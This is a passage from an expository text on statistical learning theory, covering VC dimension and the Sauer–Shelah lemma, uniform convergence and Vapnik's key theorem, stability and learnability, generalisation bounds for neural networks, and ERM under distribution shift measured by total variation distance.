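We prove the claim by induction on the number of points. We set one point aside. Some labellings of the others occur with only one label on that point, and some occur with both, so the total number of labellings is the number on the other points plus the number that occur with both labels. By the induction hypothesis, the first number is at most the number of shattered subsets that omit the point. If the labellings that occur with both labels shatter a subset, H also shatters that subset with the point added. So, again by the induction hypothesis, the second number is at most the number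 of shattered subsets that contain the point.

For thresholds and r points, the shattered subsets are the empty set and the r single points, so there are r + 1 of them, which is exactly the number of labellings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a weaker form of the lemma in 1971, and Sauer and Shelah separately published the lemma itself in 1972. According to a story that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David repeat, Shelah's colleague Perles proved it twice, having forgotten his first proof.

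### A second sample and random swaps

We cannot simply replace |H| with the number of labellings in the union bound, because two hypotheses that label the sample identically have the same empirical risk but may have different true risks. The list of labellings also depends on the sample, and Hoeffding's inequality applies only to hypotheses chosen independently of it.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis solve both problems with an imaginary second sample of n observations, used only in the proof. Suppose that on the real sample some hypothesis has an empirical risk more than ε away from its true risk. This hypothesis does not depend on the second sample, so if n ≥ 2/ε², its average loss there is within ε/2 of its true risk with probability at least ½. When it is, the hypothesis's average losses on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. The probability of a misleading real sample is therefore at most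 twice the probability that the average losses on the two samples differ by ε/2 or more for some hypothesis, which does not involve the unknown risk R(h).

Now pool the 2n observations. They are independent draws from the same distribution, so we can shuffle them and deal them into two halves without changing any probability. Once the pool is fixed, only the deal is random, and H has at most m(2n) labellings of the pool. For each labelling, the errors are fixed, and a random deal seldom puts many more of them in one half than in the other. The probability that the error rates of the halves differ by ε/2 or more is at most 2·exp(−nε²/8). The union bound over the labellings is now valid, and it gives

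Pr(uniform deviation > ε) ≤ 4·m(2n)·exp(−nε²/8).

Modern textbooks often replace the shuffle with coin tosses. They pair each real observation with an imaginary one and swap the two if a coin lands heads. The random signs in Rademacher complexity come from these swaps.

If the VC dimension is finite, m(2n) grows no faster than a power of n, and the exponential factor shrinks much faster than m(2n) grows. The uniform deviation therefore converges to zero for every distribution P, including continuous ones. If m(2n) is 2²ⁿ, as it is for the class of all open sets, the bound exceeds 1 at every sample size.

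The constants are larger than necessary. For the papaya rectangles with ε = δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 172,000 observations, while the discretisation trick, with four 64-bit numbers per rectangle, requires only about 36,000. But the formula would still require about 172,000 if the computer stored each number with a million bits.

### The rate for a given VC dimension

Combined with the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the 1971 bound limits the uniform deviation to a constant times √(d·ln(n)/n) for a fixed confidence. A finer argument removes the logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, as Hajek and Raginsky state the result, ERM under the 0–1 loss has an excess risk of at most

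C·√(d/n) + √( 2·ln(1/δ) / n ),

where C is a constant that does not depend on n, P or the class. The finer argument, called chaining, groups similar hypotheses and pays separately for the small differences within each group, whereas the union bound treats all labellings as unrelated.

The number of observations needed for a uniform deviation of ε is then, up to constant factors,

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

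Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that this order is also necessary if the sample size has to work for every P. The formula is the same as for TV, with the VC dimension d in place of the number of outcomes k. The formulas match because convergence in TV is the special case in which the list contains every event. The set of all events on k outcomes shatters all k of them, so its VC dimension is k.

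Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*, uses the bound without the logarithm to study learners whose predictions must also be consistent. Two learners with separate samples and the same random seed must agree on any given input with probability at least 1 − ρ. When there are finitely or countably many inputs, the sample size required for an excess risk of at most α with probability at least 1 − β is of order d/(ρ²α²) + log(1/β)/α². The method trains about 1/ρ² separate empirical risk minimisers, each on about d/α² observations, and combines their predictions, so the consistency requirement adds a factor of 1/ρ² only to the term that depends on d.

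The VC dimension applies to rules with two possible labels. Similar measures exist for rules that predict numbers, such as the fat-shattering dimension, which requires the predictions to pass above and below chosen levels by a minimum margin.

### When every rule is allowed

If H contains every possible rule, restricting the comparison to H may bring no benefit. When each input has a fixed label, any set of possible observations is the error event of the rule that mislabels exactly the inputs in that set, so the uniform deviation equals TV. When labels are partly random, the uniform deviation can be smaller, because no rule is wrong about both labels of the same input.

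The no-free-lunch theorem shows that other learning algorithms cannot avoid the problem either. Its proof pairs labellings that differ only on one input missing from the sample. Both labellings in a pair produce the same sample, so the algorithm makes the same prediction for the missing input, which is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. Any algorithm therefore errs on half of the missing inputs when averaged over all labellings, and at least one labelling is as bad as the average.

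Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David leave a stronger version as an exercise. If there are at least k times as many inputs as observations, the algorithm has an expected risk of at least ½ − 1/(2k) on some noise-free problem. With ten times as many inputs, this bound is 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

A learner therefore has to see nearly the whole domain to do well on every labelling. With 20 yes-or-no measurements and equally likely inputs, an average risk of 5% over all labellings requires a sample that contains about 90% of the 1,048,576 inputs. Because many draws repeat earlier ones, this takes about 2.4 million observations. The TV guarantee requires many more because the frequencies must also be accurate, but both sample sizes double with each added measurement.

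The pairing argument works for any class that shatters 2n points, because P can put all its probability on those points. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so no fixed number of observations is enough for all distributions. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David compare such a class to someone whose explanations are worthless because they can explain every phenomenon.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes that any procedure that maps data to predictions must have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. In ERM, the choice of H supplies this bias. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) replies that real problems share a lot of structure, so the theorems may not restrict machine learning in practice. Averaging over all labellings gives almost all the weight to patterns that look like coin tosses,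 which few people try to predict. The structure shared by real problems is a reason to expect that one bias can suit many of them, though a bias is still needed.

### A faster rate when the error is low

The bounds so far, like Hoeffding's inequality, have to cover hypotheses with a risk near ½. With 10,000 observations, the empirical risk of such a hypothesis has a standard deviation of 0.005, compared with 0.001 for a hypothesis with a risk of 0.01. ERM usually selects a hypothesis with a low risk, so a bound that accounts for the variance can be much tighter.

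Vapnik obtains one by dividing each deviation R(h) − R̂(h) by √R(h), which is close to the standard deviation of a single loss when the risk is small. Let

A = [ d·(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(1/δ) ] / n.

His basic bound is R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √A for every h in H, with probability at least 1 − δ. The sharper bound is

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2A·( 1 + √(1 + R̂(h)/A) ).

For the papaya rectangles, with 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, A is about 0.0041. The two bounds then give the following upper limits on the risk.

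| Training error | Basic bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.114 | 0.088 |
| 0.20 | 0.264 | 0.266 |

In the realisable case, ERM always has a training error of 0, and the sharper bound becomes 4A. Apart from the logarithm, this shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to a million observations reduces the basic bound from 0.064 to 0.0077, and the sharper one from 0.016 to 0.00024.

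A finite class shows where the faster rate comes from. A hypothesis with a risk above ε makes no mistakes on n observations with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any such hypothesis has a perfect record is at most |H|·exp(−εn). If some hypothesis has zero risk, ERM's choice therefore has a risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

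n ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

For 1,000 hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.05, about 200 observations are enough, instead of 2,120. The exponent contains ε instead of ε² because the learner can rule out a hypothesis after a single mistake, without estimating its risk accurately.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a direct proof for the threshold example. They mark off a strip of weights on each side of the true threshold t, each with probability ε. If the sample contains a papaya from each strip, any threshold that fits the sample lies between the weights of these two papayas, so its risk is at most ε. The sample misses a given strip with probability at most exp(−εn), so ln(2/δ)/ε observations suffice. For ε = δ = 0.05 this is 74, whereas the bound on the gap between F and F̂ requires about 2,950.

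The uniform deviation does not shrink at the faster rate. Suppose half of all papayas weigh less than t. The rule "all are tasty" then has a risk of ½, and with 10,000 observations its empirical risk typically differs from this by about 0.005. Yet ERM's choice has a risk of at most 0.0004 with 95% confidence. The error for "all are tasty" does no harm, because that rule makes about 5,000 mistakes on the sample and ERM never selects it.

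## Whether ERM needs uniform convergence

When the uniform deviation is small, ERM has a small excess risk. Vapnik held the converse, that ERM cannot be consistent without uniform convergence. This is true for yes-or-no labels if the guarantee must hold for every distribution. With other losses, ERM can succeed without uniform convergence, and on some problems ERM fails but another rule succeeds.

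### The key theorem

Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, calls his claim the key theorem of learning theory. For losses with an upper limit, ERM is consistent if and only if

sup [R(h) − R̂(h)] → 0, taken over all h in H,

where the arrow means that the probability of exceeding any fixed positive number goes to zero as n grows.

This condition is one-sided uniform convergence. It limits only how far a sample can underestimate a risk, while the uniform deviation also counts overestimates. Overestimates matter only for the best hypothesis, h*, and the law of large numbers makes the overestimate of its risk small.

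One of the two kinds of convergence can hold without the other. Suppose that weight is continuous and that each hypothesis in H is wrong only at a finite list of weights. Suppose also that for every sample, some hypothesis in H is wrong at exactly the sampled weights. Every hypothesis has a risk of 0, so ERM cannot choose badly. But the hypothesis that is wrong at the sampled weights has an empirical risk of 1, so the uniform deviation is always 1, even though R(h) − R̂(h) is never above 0.

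Vapnik concludes that any analysis of ERM must be worst-case, because the condition depends on the hypothesis whose risk the sample underestimates most.

### A hypothesis that always wins

The theorem is false if "consistent" means only that the risk of ERM's choice converges to the smallest risk in H. In the memoriser's problem, let the loss be 0.5 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. A memoriser then has an empirical risk of 0.5 and a risk of 0.9. Add a hypothesis that makes no prediction and has a loss of 0.4 on every observation. ERM always selects this hypothesis, so its excess risk is 0. Yet for every sample, some memoriser's empirical risk is 0.4 below its risk.

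*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) describes how Vapnik excluded such cases, which he regarded as trivial, by replacing consistency with strict consistency. Strict consistency requires that, for every number c, the smallest empirical risk among the hypotheses with R(h) ≥ c converges to the smallest risk among those hypotheses. This means that after we discard the good hypotheses, those with risk below c, the smallest training error among the rest must still be an accurate estimate of their smallest risk.

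In the example, setting c = 0.5 removes the hypothesis with the fixed fee. Of the remaining hypotheses, "always positive" has the lowest risk, 0.6, but the memorisers keep the smallest empirical risk at 0.5. ERM is therefore consistent but not strictly consistent.

Strict consistency is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, for each distribution separately. The convergence follows from applying strict consistency at finitely many risk levels c, spaced ε/2 apart from 0 to 1. Because there are finitely many levels, for large n it is very likely that, for every c, no hypothesis with a risk of at least c has an empirical risk below c − ε/2. Every hypothesis has a risk less than ε/2 above one of these levels, so its empirical risk is then greater than its risk minus ε.

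### Why the conditions coincide for yes-or-no labels

Under the 0–1 loss, no hypothesis in a rich class can beat all the others on every observation, because many of them reach the lowest possible loss, 0, on any given observation.

A problem is learnable if some rule, not necessarily ERM, has an expected excess risk that goes to zero at a rate that holds for every distribution. For yes-or-no labels, a finite VC dimension, uniform convergence, the success of ERM and learnability are all equivalent, because each implies the next and the last implies the first. A finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence for every distribution. Uniform convergence makes ERM succeed, by the 2ε guarantee, and the problem is then learnable. If the problem is learnable, the class must have a finite VC dimension, by the no-free-lunch argument.

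The last step depends on the 0–1 loss, under which a class that lacks uniform convergence cannot be learned. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that learnability and uniform convergence are also equivalent for numerical predictions under the squared loss, with the fat-shattering dimension in place of the VC dimension.

The equivalence also depends on requiring a guarantee for every distribution. If P puts all its probability on two inputs, the empirical risks converge uniformly for every class, even those with infinite VC dimension. For a single distribution, Vapnik's condition for two-sided convergence is that the expected logarithm of the number of ways H can label the sample grows more slowly than n.

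### A learnable problem on which ERM fails

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues construct a problem with a different kind of loss. The learner wants to find the centre of a cloud of points in a space with d coordinates, but each observation records only some of a point's coordinates. A hypothesis h is any point within distance 1 of the origin. Its loss is its distance from the observed point x, measured over the recorded coordinates only:

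ℓ(h, (x, α)) = √( Σ αⱼ · (hⱼ − xⱼ)² ),

where αⱼ is 1 if the observation records coordinate j and 0 if it does not.

Suppose that x is always the origin and that a fair coin decides whether each coordinate is recorded. The origin is then a hypothesis with risk 0. With ten observations and 1,024 coordinates, the probability that at least one coordinate is missing from all ten observations is about 63%. Let eⱼ be the point that has a 1 in such a coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Its empirical risk is 0, because no observation records the only coordinate in which it is wrong. Its risk is ½, because each future observation has a probability of ½ of recording that coordinate. ERM may therefore return eⱼ, with excess risk ½. If there are infinitely many coordinates, then with probability one some coordinate is missing from every observation, however large the sample.

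Here the origin also has an empirical risk of 0, so a learner who broke ties well would avoid the mistake. To close this loophole, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to the loss,

0.01 · Σ 2⁻ʲ · (hⱼ − 1)².

When no observation records coordinate j, only this term depends on hⱼ, and it pulls hⱼ towards 1. The empirical risk now has a single minimiser, which lies at distance 1 from the origin. Each coordinate is recorded half the time, so the squared length of the minimiser's recorded part is ½ on average. That length is at most 1, so it is at least as large as its square, and the minimiser's risk is therefore at least ½. The origin's risk is at most 0.01, so ERM fails at every sample size even though the minimiser is unique.

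The problem is still learnable. Instead of the empirical risk alone, the learner can minimise

R̂(h) + (λ/2) · ‖h‖²,

where ‖h‖ is the distance of h from the origin and λ is a small positive number that shrinks like 1/√n. Adding a penalty of this kind is called regularisation. In the version without the extra term, eⱼ now costs λ/2 and the origin costs 0, so the learner chooses the origin.

In general, suppose that the loss is convex in h and changes by at most the distance that h moves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then bound the excess risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

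(4/√(δn)) · (1 + 8/(δn)).

For 10,000 observations and 95% confidence this is about 0.18, whatever the number of coordinates.

The penalty does not work by restricting the learner to a smaller class with a small uniform deviation, because even within distance r of the origin, the point r·eⱼ has an empirical risk that is r/2 too low. A fixed limit on ‖h‖ could not replace the penalty either. The limit would have to shrink to 0 if x is always the origin, but approach 1 if x is always e₁. The penalty works in both cases because a small λ cannot outweigh the evidence from coordinates that the observations record.

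### Stability

The penalised rule succeeds because no single observation has much influence on which hypothesis it chooses. A learning rule is stable if replacing one observation in the sample changes the loss of the chosen hypothesis only slightly, on average over the n observations that could be replaced.

The penalty makes the rule stable because moving a distance D from the minimiser of the penalised objective raises that objective by at least (λ/2)·D². Replacing one of n observations changes the difference in the objective between two hypotheses at distance D by at most 2D/n. If D is the distance between the hypotheses chosen before and after the replacement, then (λ/2)·D² is at most 2D/n, so D is at most 4/(λn). The loss on any observation changes by no more than this. Without the penalty, a single new observation can record the coordinate in which eⱼ is wrong, and ERM may then choose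 a point √2 away.

A stable rule has a training error close to its risk on average. Let zᵢ be an observation in the sample and z′ᵢ a fresh one. Both come from the same distribution, so the expected loss at zᵢ of the hypothesis trained on the original sample equals the expected loss at z′ᵢ of the hypothesis trained with z′ᵢ in place of zᵢ. The expected gap between risk and training error is therefore the average amount by which the loss at z′ᵢ falls when z′ᵢ replaces zᵢ in the sample, which is small for a stable rule. The training error of ERM is also at most R̂(h*), whose expected value is R(h*). So if ERM is stable, its expected excess risk is at most the average effect of a replacement, whatever the size of H.

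Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem is learnable if and only if some rule is stable and comes close to minimising the empirical risk as n grows. Neither condition is enough alone. A rule that ignores the sample and always returns the same hypothesis is stable but learns nothing. In the example with missing coordinates, ERM minimises the empirical risk but is unstable.

The proof that every learnable problem has a stable rule starts with a rule that learns the problem and applies it to only √n of the n observations. With 10,000 observations the new rule uses 100, and it is stable because replacing any of the other 9,900 doesn't change its output. The unused observations act as a test set, which keeps the training error close to the risk. The training error is also close to the smallest in H, because a rule that learns under every distribution also learns under P̂, where risk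 equals empirical risk. The new rule wastes most of the data, but the proof only needs a stable rule to exist.

In *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for ERM itself. ERM succeeds for every distribution if and only if deleting one observation has, on average, little effect on the loss at that observation.

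### ERM without uniform convergence

If we count the penalty as part of the loss and keep λ fixed, the penalised rule is ERM for a new loss. With λ = ½, the point eⱼ has empirical risk 0.25 and risk 0.75. If there are infinitely many coordinates, the uniform deviation is therefore at least ½ at every sample size. But ERM is stable, and its expected excess risk is at most 18/n.

Unlike the case of the hypothesis with the fixed fee, this one has no hypothesis that is best on every observation. The origin is best if x is always the origin, but not if x is always e₁. Strict consistency still fails, because the smallest empirical risk among the hypotheses with a risk of at least 0.75 is at most 0.25. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that Vapnik's stricter definition excludes problems that are far from trivial.

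Restricting uniform convergence to hypotheses near the best one would not help either. Van der Laan derives many rates for ERM from bounds restricted in this way. But a point t·eⱼ close to the origin has a risk of t/2 + t²/4, and its empirical risk is lower by t/2, so the error is nearly as large as the risk itself.

### Two ERM rules for the same class

With more than two labels, how ERM chooses between hypotheses that fit the sample equally well can decide whether it learns at all. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2011) shows this with labels that name sets of inputs. For each set A, a hypothesis gives the label "A" to every input in A and an asterisk to every other input. A single observation labelled "A" identifies the hypothesis. If the sample contains only asterisks, many hypotheses fit it perfectly, and ERM may return any of them.

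One ERM rule then predicts an asterisk everywhere. Its risk exceeds ε only if the true set A has probability above ε and no observation falls in A. This happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so 60 observations are enough for ε = δ = 0.05.

Another ERM rule takes A to be the set of all inputs missing from the sample. Suppose every true label is an asterisk, one input has probability 0.9, and a million others share the remaining 0.1 equally. This rule is wrong on every input missing from the sample. To bring its risk down to 0.05, the sample must include half of the million rare inputs, which takes about 6.9 million observations. With infinitely many inputs, no sample size is enough for all distributions.

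Both rules choose from the same class, so the uniform deviation cannot explain why one needs 60 observations and the other millions. Daniely and colleagues suggest, as a rough principle, that for each possible truth a good ERM rule should have few hypotheses it might return. If every true label is an asterisk, the first rule can return only one hypothesis, while the second can return a different one for every sample. With yes-or-no labels, by contrast, every ERM rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more observations than the best possible rule.

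### Neural networks and random labels

A neural network computes its prediction in layers, using weights that a training algorithm adjusts to reduce the loss on the sample. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They then trained the same networks again with random labels in place of the original training labels. The table gives results for training without weight decay or data augmentation, two common forms of regularisation.

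| Network | Number of weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| perceptron with three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks also fitted the true labels perfectly. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

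For the Inception network, the gap between training and test error was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on the class and the sample size must hold in both cases, so it cannot be below 90 points. The VC dimension therefore cannot give a useful bound. Rademacher complexity does not help either, since it measures how well a class can fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also rule out uniform stability, a strong form of stability that does not depend on the labels.

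A possible reply was that training reaches only a small part of the class. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why the experiment undermines this reply. If the reachable part were simple, the training errors of its hypotheses would be close to their true errors, so the networks would have had high training errors on random labels.

They also describe a limit that applies to any network with a training error of 0. If label noise makes even the best possible rule wrong 10% of the time, the network's risk is at least 0.10. No valid bound on the gap between risk and training error can then be below 0.10, even with unlimited data, although the network's excess risk may be very small.

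### A sample that misleads about good classifiers

Zhang and colleagues' experiment did not rule out a bound that covers only the networks training produces from the real data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, construct a linear problem in which even that bound fails. Each input has a signal, which points in one direction for positive labels and in the opposite direction for negative ones. Each input also has D coordinates of random noise, where D is much larger than n. One step of gradient descent gives a classifier whose weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1.

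The classifier is right whenever its output has the same sign as the label. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 toward the correct sign. If D is 10,000 times n, the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation about 0.3, so mistakes are extremely rare. On a training input, the noise matches a term in the classifier and adds about 32, for a total of about 36. Reversing the noise in every training input changes the total to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every reversed input wrong.

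The noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as probable as the original. Uniform convergence lets us exclude a small fraction δ of samples, but we must exclude the same ones for every hypothesis. If δ is at most ¼, then for at least half of all samples we keep both the sample and its reversal. The class therefore contains a classifier with a risk near 0 and an empirical risk of 1 on some sample that we have kept. Any bound on the uniform deviation is then close to 1, even if every classifier in the class has a risk near 0.

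These errors are overestimates of risk, which one-sided uniform convergence permits. A sample cannot underestimate any of these risks by much, because they are all close to 0. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but existing techniques give two-sided bounds. Their result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation.

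They found the same pattern in a network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly like 1/√n. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of the moved points.

In another experiment, on handwritten digits, they compared published bounds with actual test errors. With ten times as much data, the test error fell to about 37% of its previous value, while the bounds grew almost fivefold. The bounds behaved better when each training step used more images.

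### Replies and newer bounds

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the trained classifier. If g is the substitute, then

R(ĥ) = R̂(g) + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R(ĥ) − R(g)].

The substitute may have a higher training error than ĥ, but it comes from a class with a small uniform deviation. In the linear example, setting the noise part of the classifier to zero leaves few weights and hardly changes the risk. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this substitute and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original classifier works. The formula still bounds the original classifier's risk if the last bracket is small, but showing that it is small requires a separate argument.

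*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) accepts that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in classification, where a guarantee has to cover every distribution. But it says uniform convergence may still fail to explain why a particular algorithm succeeds on a particular distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the related point that a learner can succeed without a guarantee.

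*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) defends bounds with a different margin for each hypothesis. Before seeing the data, the learner gives each hypothesis a weight w(h), and the weights add up to at most 1. If we allow h a probability of failure of δ·w(h), Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( [ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) ) for every h in H.

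A hypothesis described in b bits by a suitable code can have weight 2⁻ᵇ. For large n, a network described in n/100 bits then has a margin of about 0.06. A network that reproduces n random labels from ten classes typically needs about 3.3n bits, which gives a margin above 1. Such a bound can therefore distinguish true labels from random ones, which the VC dimension cannot do. It still fails in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, where they prove that giving each hypothesis its own margin does not help.

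Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that such results justify a preference for simple networks. The length of a description depends on the code, and some code gives even the most complicated hypothesis a short description. Other accounts appeal to gradient descent's tendency to find solutions with small weights. The classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class with low risk, but according to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no theorem does this for the simplicity of an individual network.

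*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a bound that covers all weights within a distance r of starting weights that must not depend on the data. For a sample of size n, its main term is proportional to r/√n times a factor that depends on the network's size and its sensitivity to small changes in its weights. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment with digits, the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. At that rate, and with the other factor fixed, the main term shrinks only like n^−0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data.

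*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead compares very wide networks with the simpler method they approach as width grows. The difference shrinks like one over the square root of the width, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound, for a different type of network, shrank like one over the sixth root of the width.

### Whether another rule uses the sample better

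In the realisable case with yes-or-no labels, every rule needs at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε observations, where d is the VC dimension. Daniely and colleagues cite an upper bound for ERM that has d·ln(1/ε) in place of d.

Some ERM rules need the extra logarithm. Suppose that H contains every rule that labels at most four inputs positive, so d is 4. Let P be uniform over 80 inputs, all negative. An ERM rule may label four unseen inputs positive, which gives it a risk of 0.05, until fewer than four remain unseen. Reaching that point takes about 80·ln(20), or 240, observations, whereas d/ε is 80. An ERM rule that predicts "positive" only for inputs it has seen with that label would be right from the start. In 2016 Steve Hanneke proved that a majority vote among ERM hypotheses, trained on overlapping parts of the sample, removes the logarithm for every class of finite VC dimension.

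In the agnostic case, where no hypothesis has to be perfect, any ERM rule needs only on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. No rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor for all distributions.

A better rule is possible if the learner knows more about the problem. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each input always has the same label, though perhaps no hypothesis in H gets all the labels right, and that any two hypotheses disagree on at most K inputs. Its rule combines ERM with memorisation of the labels in the sample. For a fixed VC dimension and confidence, the rule needs about K^(1/3)/ε observations, ignoring logarithmic factors, and for some classes no rule can do better. Halving ε therefore takes about twice as many observations instead of four times as many.

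Memorising helps here because inputs can repeat and a stored label is always correct. The improvement does not extend to thresholds on a continuous weight, because two different thresholds disagree on infinitely many inputs. When the number of such inputs has no limit, the required sample size again grows like 1/ε².

Under the squared loss, a learner can also gain by averaging hypotheses instead of selecting one. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, compare the two approaches for a class of M hypotheses. In the worst case, any rule that selects a single hypothesis has an expected excess risk of order √(ln(M)/n), while the best averaging rules achieve order ln(M)/n. Averaging helps because the risk of an average equals the average risk of its members minus the variance of their predictions. If a coin lands heads (1) with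 probability 0.505, predicting 1 has a risk of 0.495 and predicting 0 has a risk of 0.505, but predicting their average, 0.5, has a risk of 0.25.

The worst case for ERM changes with the sample size n, because the hardest coin at each n has a bias of about 1/√n. For any fixed problem with finitely many hypotheses, the probability that ERM has any excess risk falls exponentially with n. For a coin with a heads probability of 0.55, this probability is at most exp(−n/200), or about 0.00005 after 2,000 tosses. Several averaging rules achieve the best worst-case rate but not this exponential rate.

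Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that, for finite classes, Q-aggregation achieves a faster rate on each fixed problem without weakening the guarantee for the worst one. It takes a weighted average of hypotheses, choosing the weights by combining the average's training error with the training errors of the individual hypotheses. For countably infinite classes, they prove that no rule can fully achieve both goals, so a faster rate on each fixed problem means a weaker worst-case guarantee.

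## When the hypothesis is used on a different distribution

The guarantees so far assume that the sample comes from the distribution on which the learner will use the hypothesis. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives an everyday case where this fails: a spam filter is trained on current users' email and then installed for a new user who receives different email. A difference between the training distribution P and the target distribution Q is called distribution shift. If the TV distance between P and Q is at most τ, the shift adds at most 2τ to the limit on ERM's excess risk.

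### The extended guarantee

Let R_Q(h) be the risk of h under Q, and suppose that the uniform deviation between the sample and P is at most ε. By the lemma on bounded functions, R(h) and R_Q(h) differ by at most τ for every hypothesis. The empirical risk R̂(h) is therefore within ε + τ of R_Q(h), and the proof of the 2ε guarantee works with ε + τ in place of ε. If h_Q is the best hypothesis in H under Q, the steps are

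R_Q(ĥ) ≤ R(ĥ) + τ ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε + τ ≤ R̂(h_Q) + ε + τ ≤ R(h_Q) + 2ε + τ ≤ R_Q(h_Q) + 2ε + 2τ.

For a class of 1,000 hypotheses, about 5,900 observations give ε = 0.03 with 95% confidence. If τ is 0.01, ERM's excess risk under Q is at most 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. If the smallest training error is 0.10, then under Q the chosen hypothesis has a risk of at most 0.14 and no hypothesis in H has a risk below 0.06.

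Four times as many observations halve ε and reduce the limit to 0.05, but no amount of data from P reduces it below 0.02. The excess risk itself can also stay at 0.02. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability just under 0.50 during training and 0.51 afterwards. With enough training tosses, ERM almost certainly learns to predict tails, which has an excess risk of 0.02 under Q.

Here TV compares distributions of whole observations, labels included. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, use TV over the inputs alone, so their version of the bound needs a separate term for changes in labelling. If both markets sell papayas of the same colours and softness, but 5% of the fruits would taste good in one market and bad in the other, TV over the inputs is 0 and the extra term is twice 0.05. TV over inputs and labels together is 0.05, and the bound is the same.

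### Two continuous distributions can be close

For continuous data, TV between a sample and its source is always 1, but TV between two continuous distributions can be small. Suppose papaya weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 g in two markets, and the average is 1,000 g in one and 1,002.5 g in the other. TV between the two distributions, τ, is then about 0.01. A learner can combine this τ with an ε derived from the VC dimension, since that ε does not require the sample to be close to P in TV.

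The learner still has to know τ. Sometimes the cause of the shift puts an upper bound on it. If 1% of the papayas now come from a new farm and the rest are as before, τ is at most 0.01, whatever the new fruits are like. Samples from P and Q help much less. *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004) cites a result that, with N possible outcomes, some pairs of distributions are far apart in TV but samples much smaller than N^(2/3) are unlikely to reveal the difference. With infinitely many outcomes, no fixed sample size is enough.

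TV also counts differences that hardly matter. In an example based on one by Kifer and colleagues, P is uniform between 0 and 1, and Q is uniform over the same numbers except those whose ninth decimal digit is 5. The TV between them is 0.1 (0.2 in their convention, which doubles it), but the probabilities they assign to any interval differ by at most about a billionth.

The bound is uninformative when P and Q have no outcomes in common. Suppose a papaya tastes good if it weighs at least 1,000 g. One market's scale shows only even numbers of grams, from 600 to 1,398, and the other's only odd numbers, from 601 to 1,399, with all 400 readings equally likely in each. TV is 1, so the bound allows any excess risk, even though the threshold of 1,000 g makes no mistakes in either market.

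### Distances that depend on the class

Kifer and colleagues solve the problem by defining the distance as the largest difference in probability over a chosen collection of events that matter. Someone monitoring pollution might choose all the circles or rectangles on a map. If the collection has a finite VC dimension, the sample size needed to estimate the distance does not depend on the number of possible outcomes. Their method for detecting change keeps one window of old data fixed, slides another over the newest data, and raises an alarm when the distance between the two exceeds a limit. Detecting a small, lasting change takes larger windows than detecting a sudden, large one.

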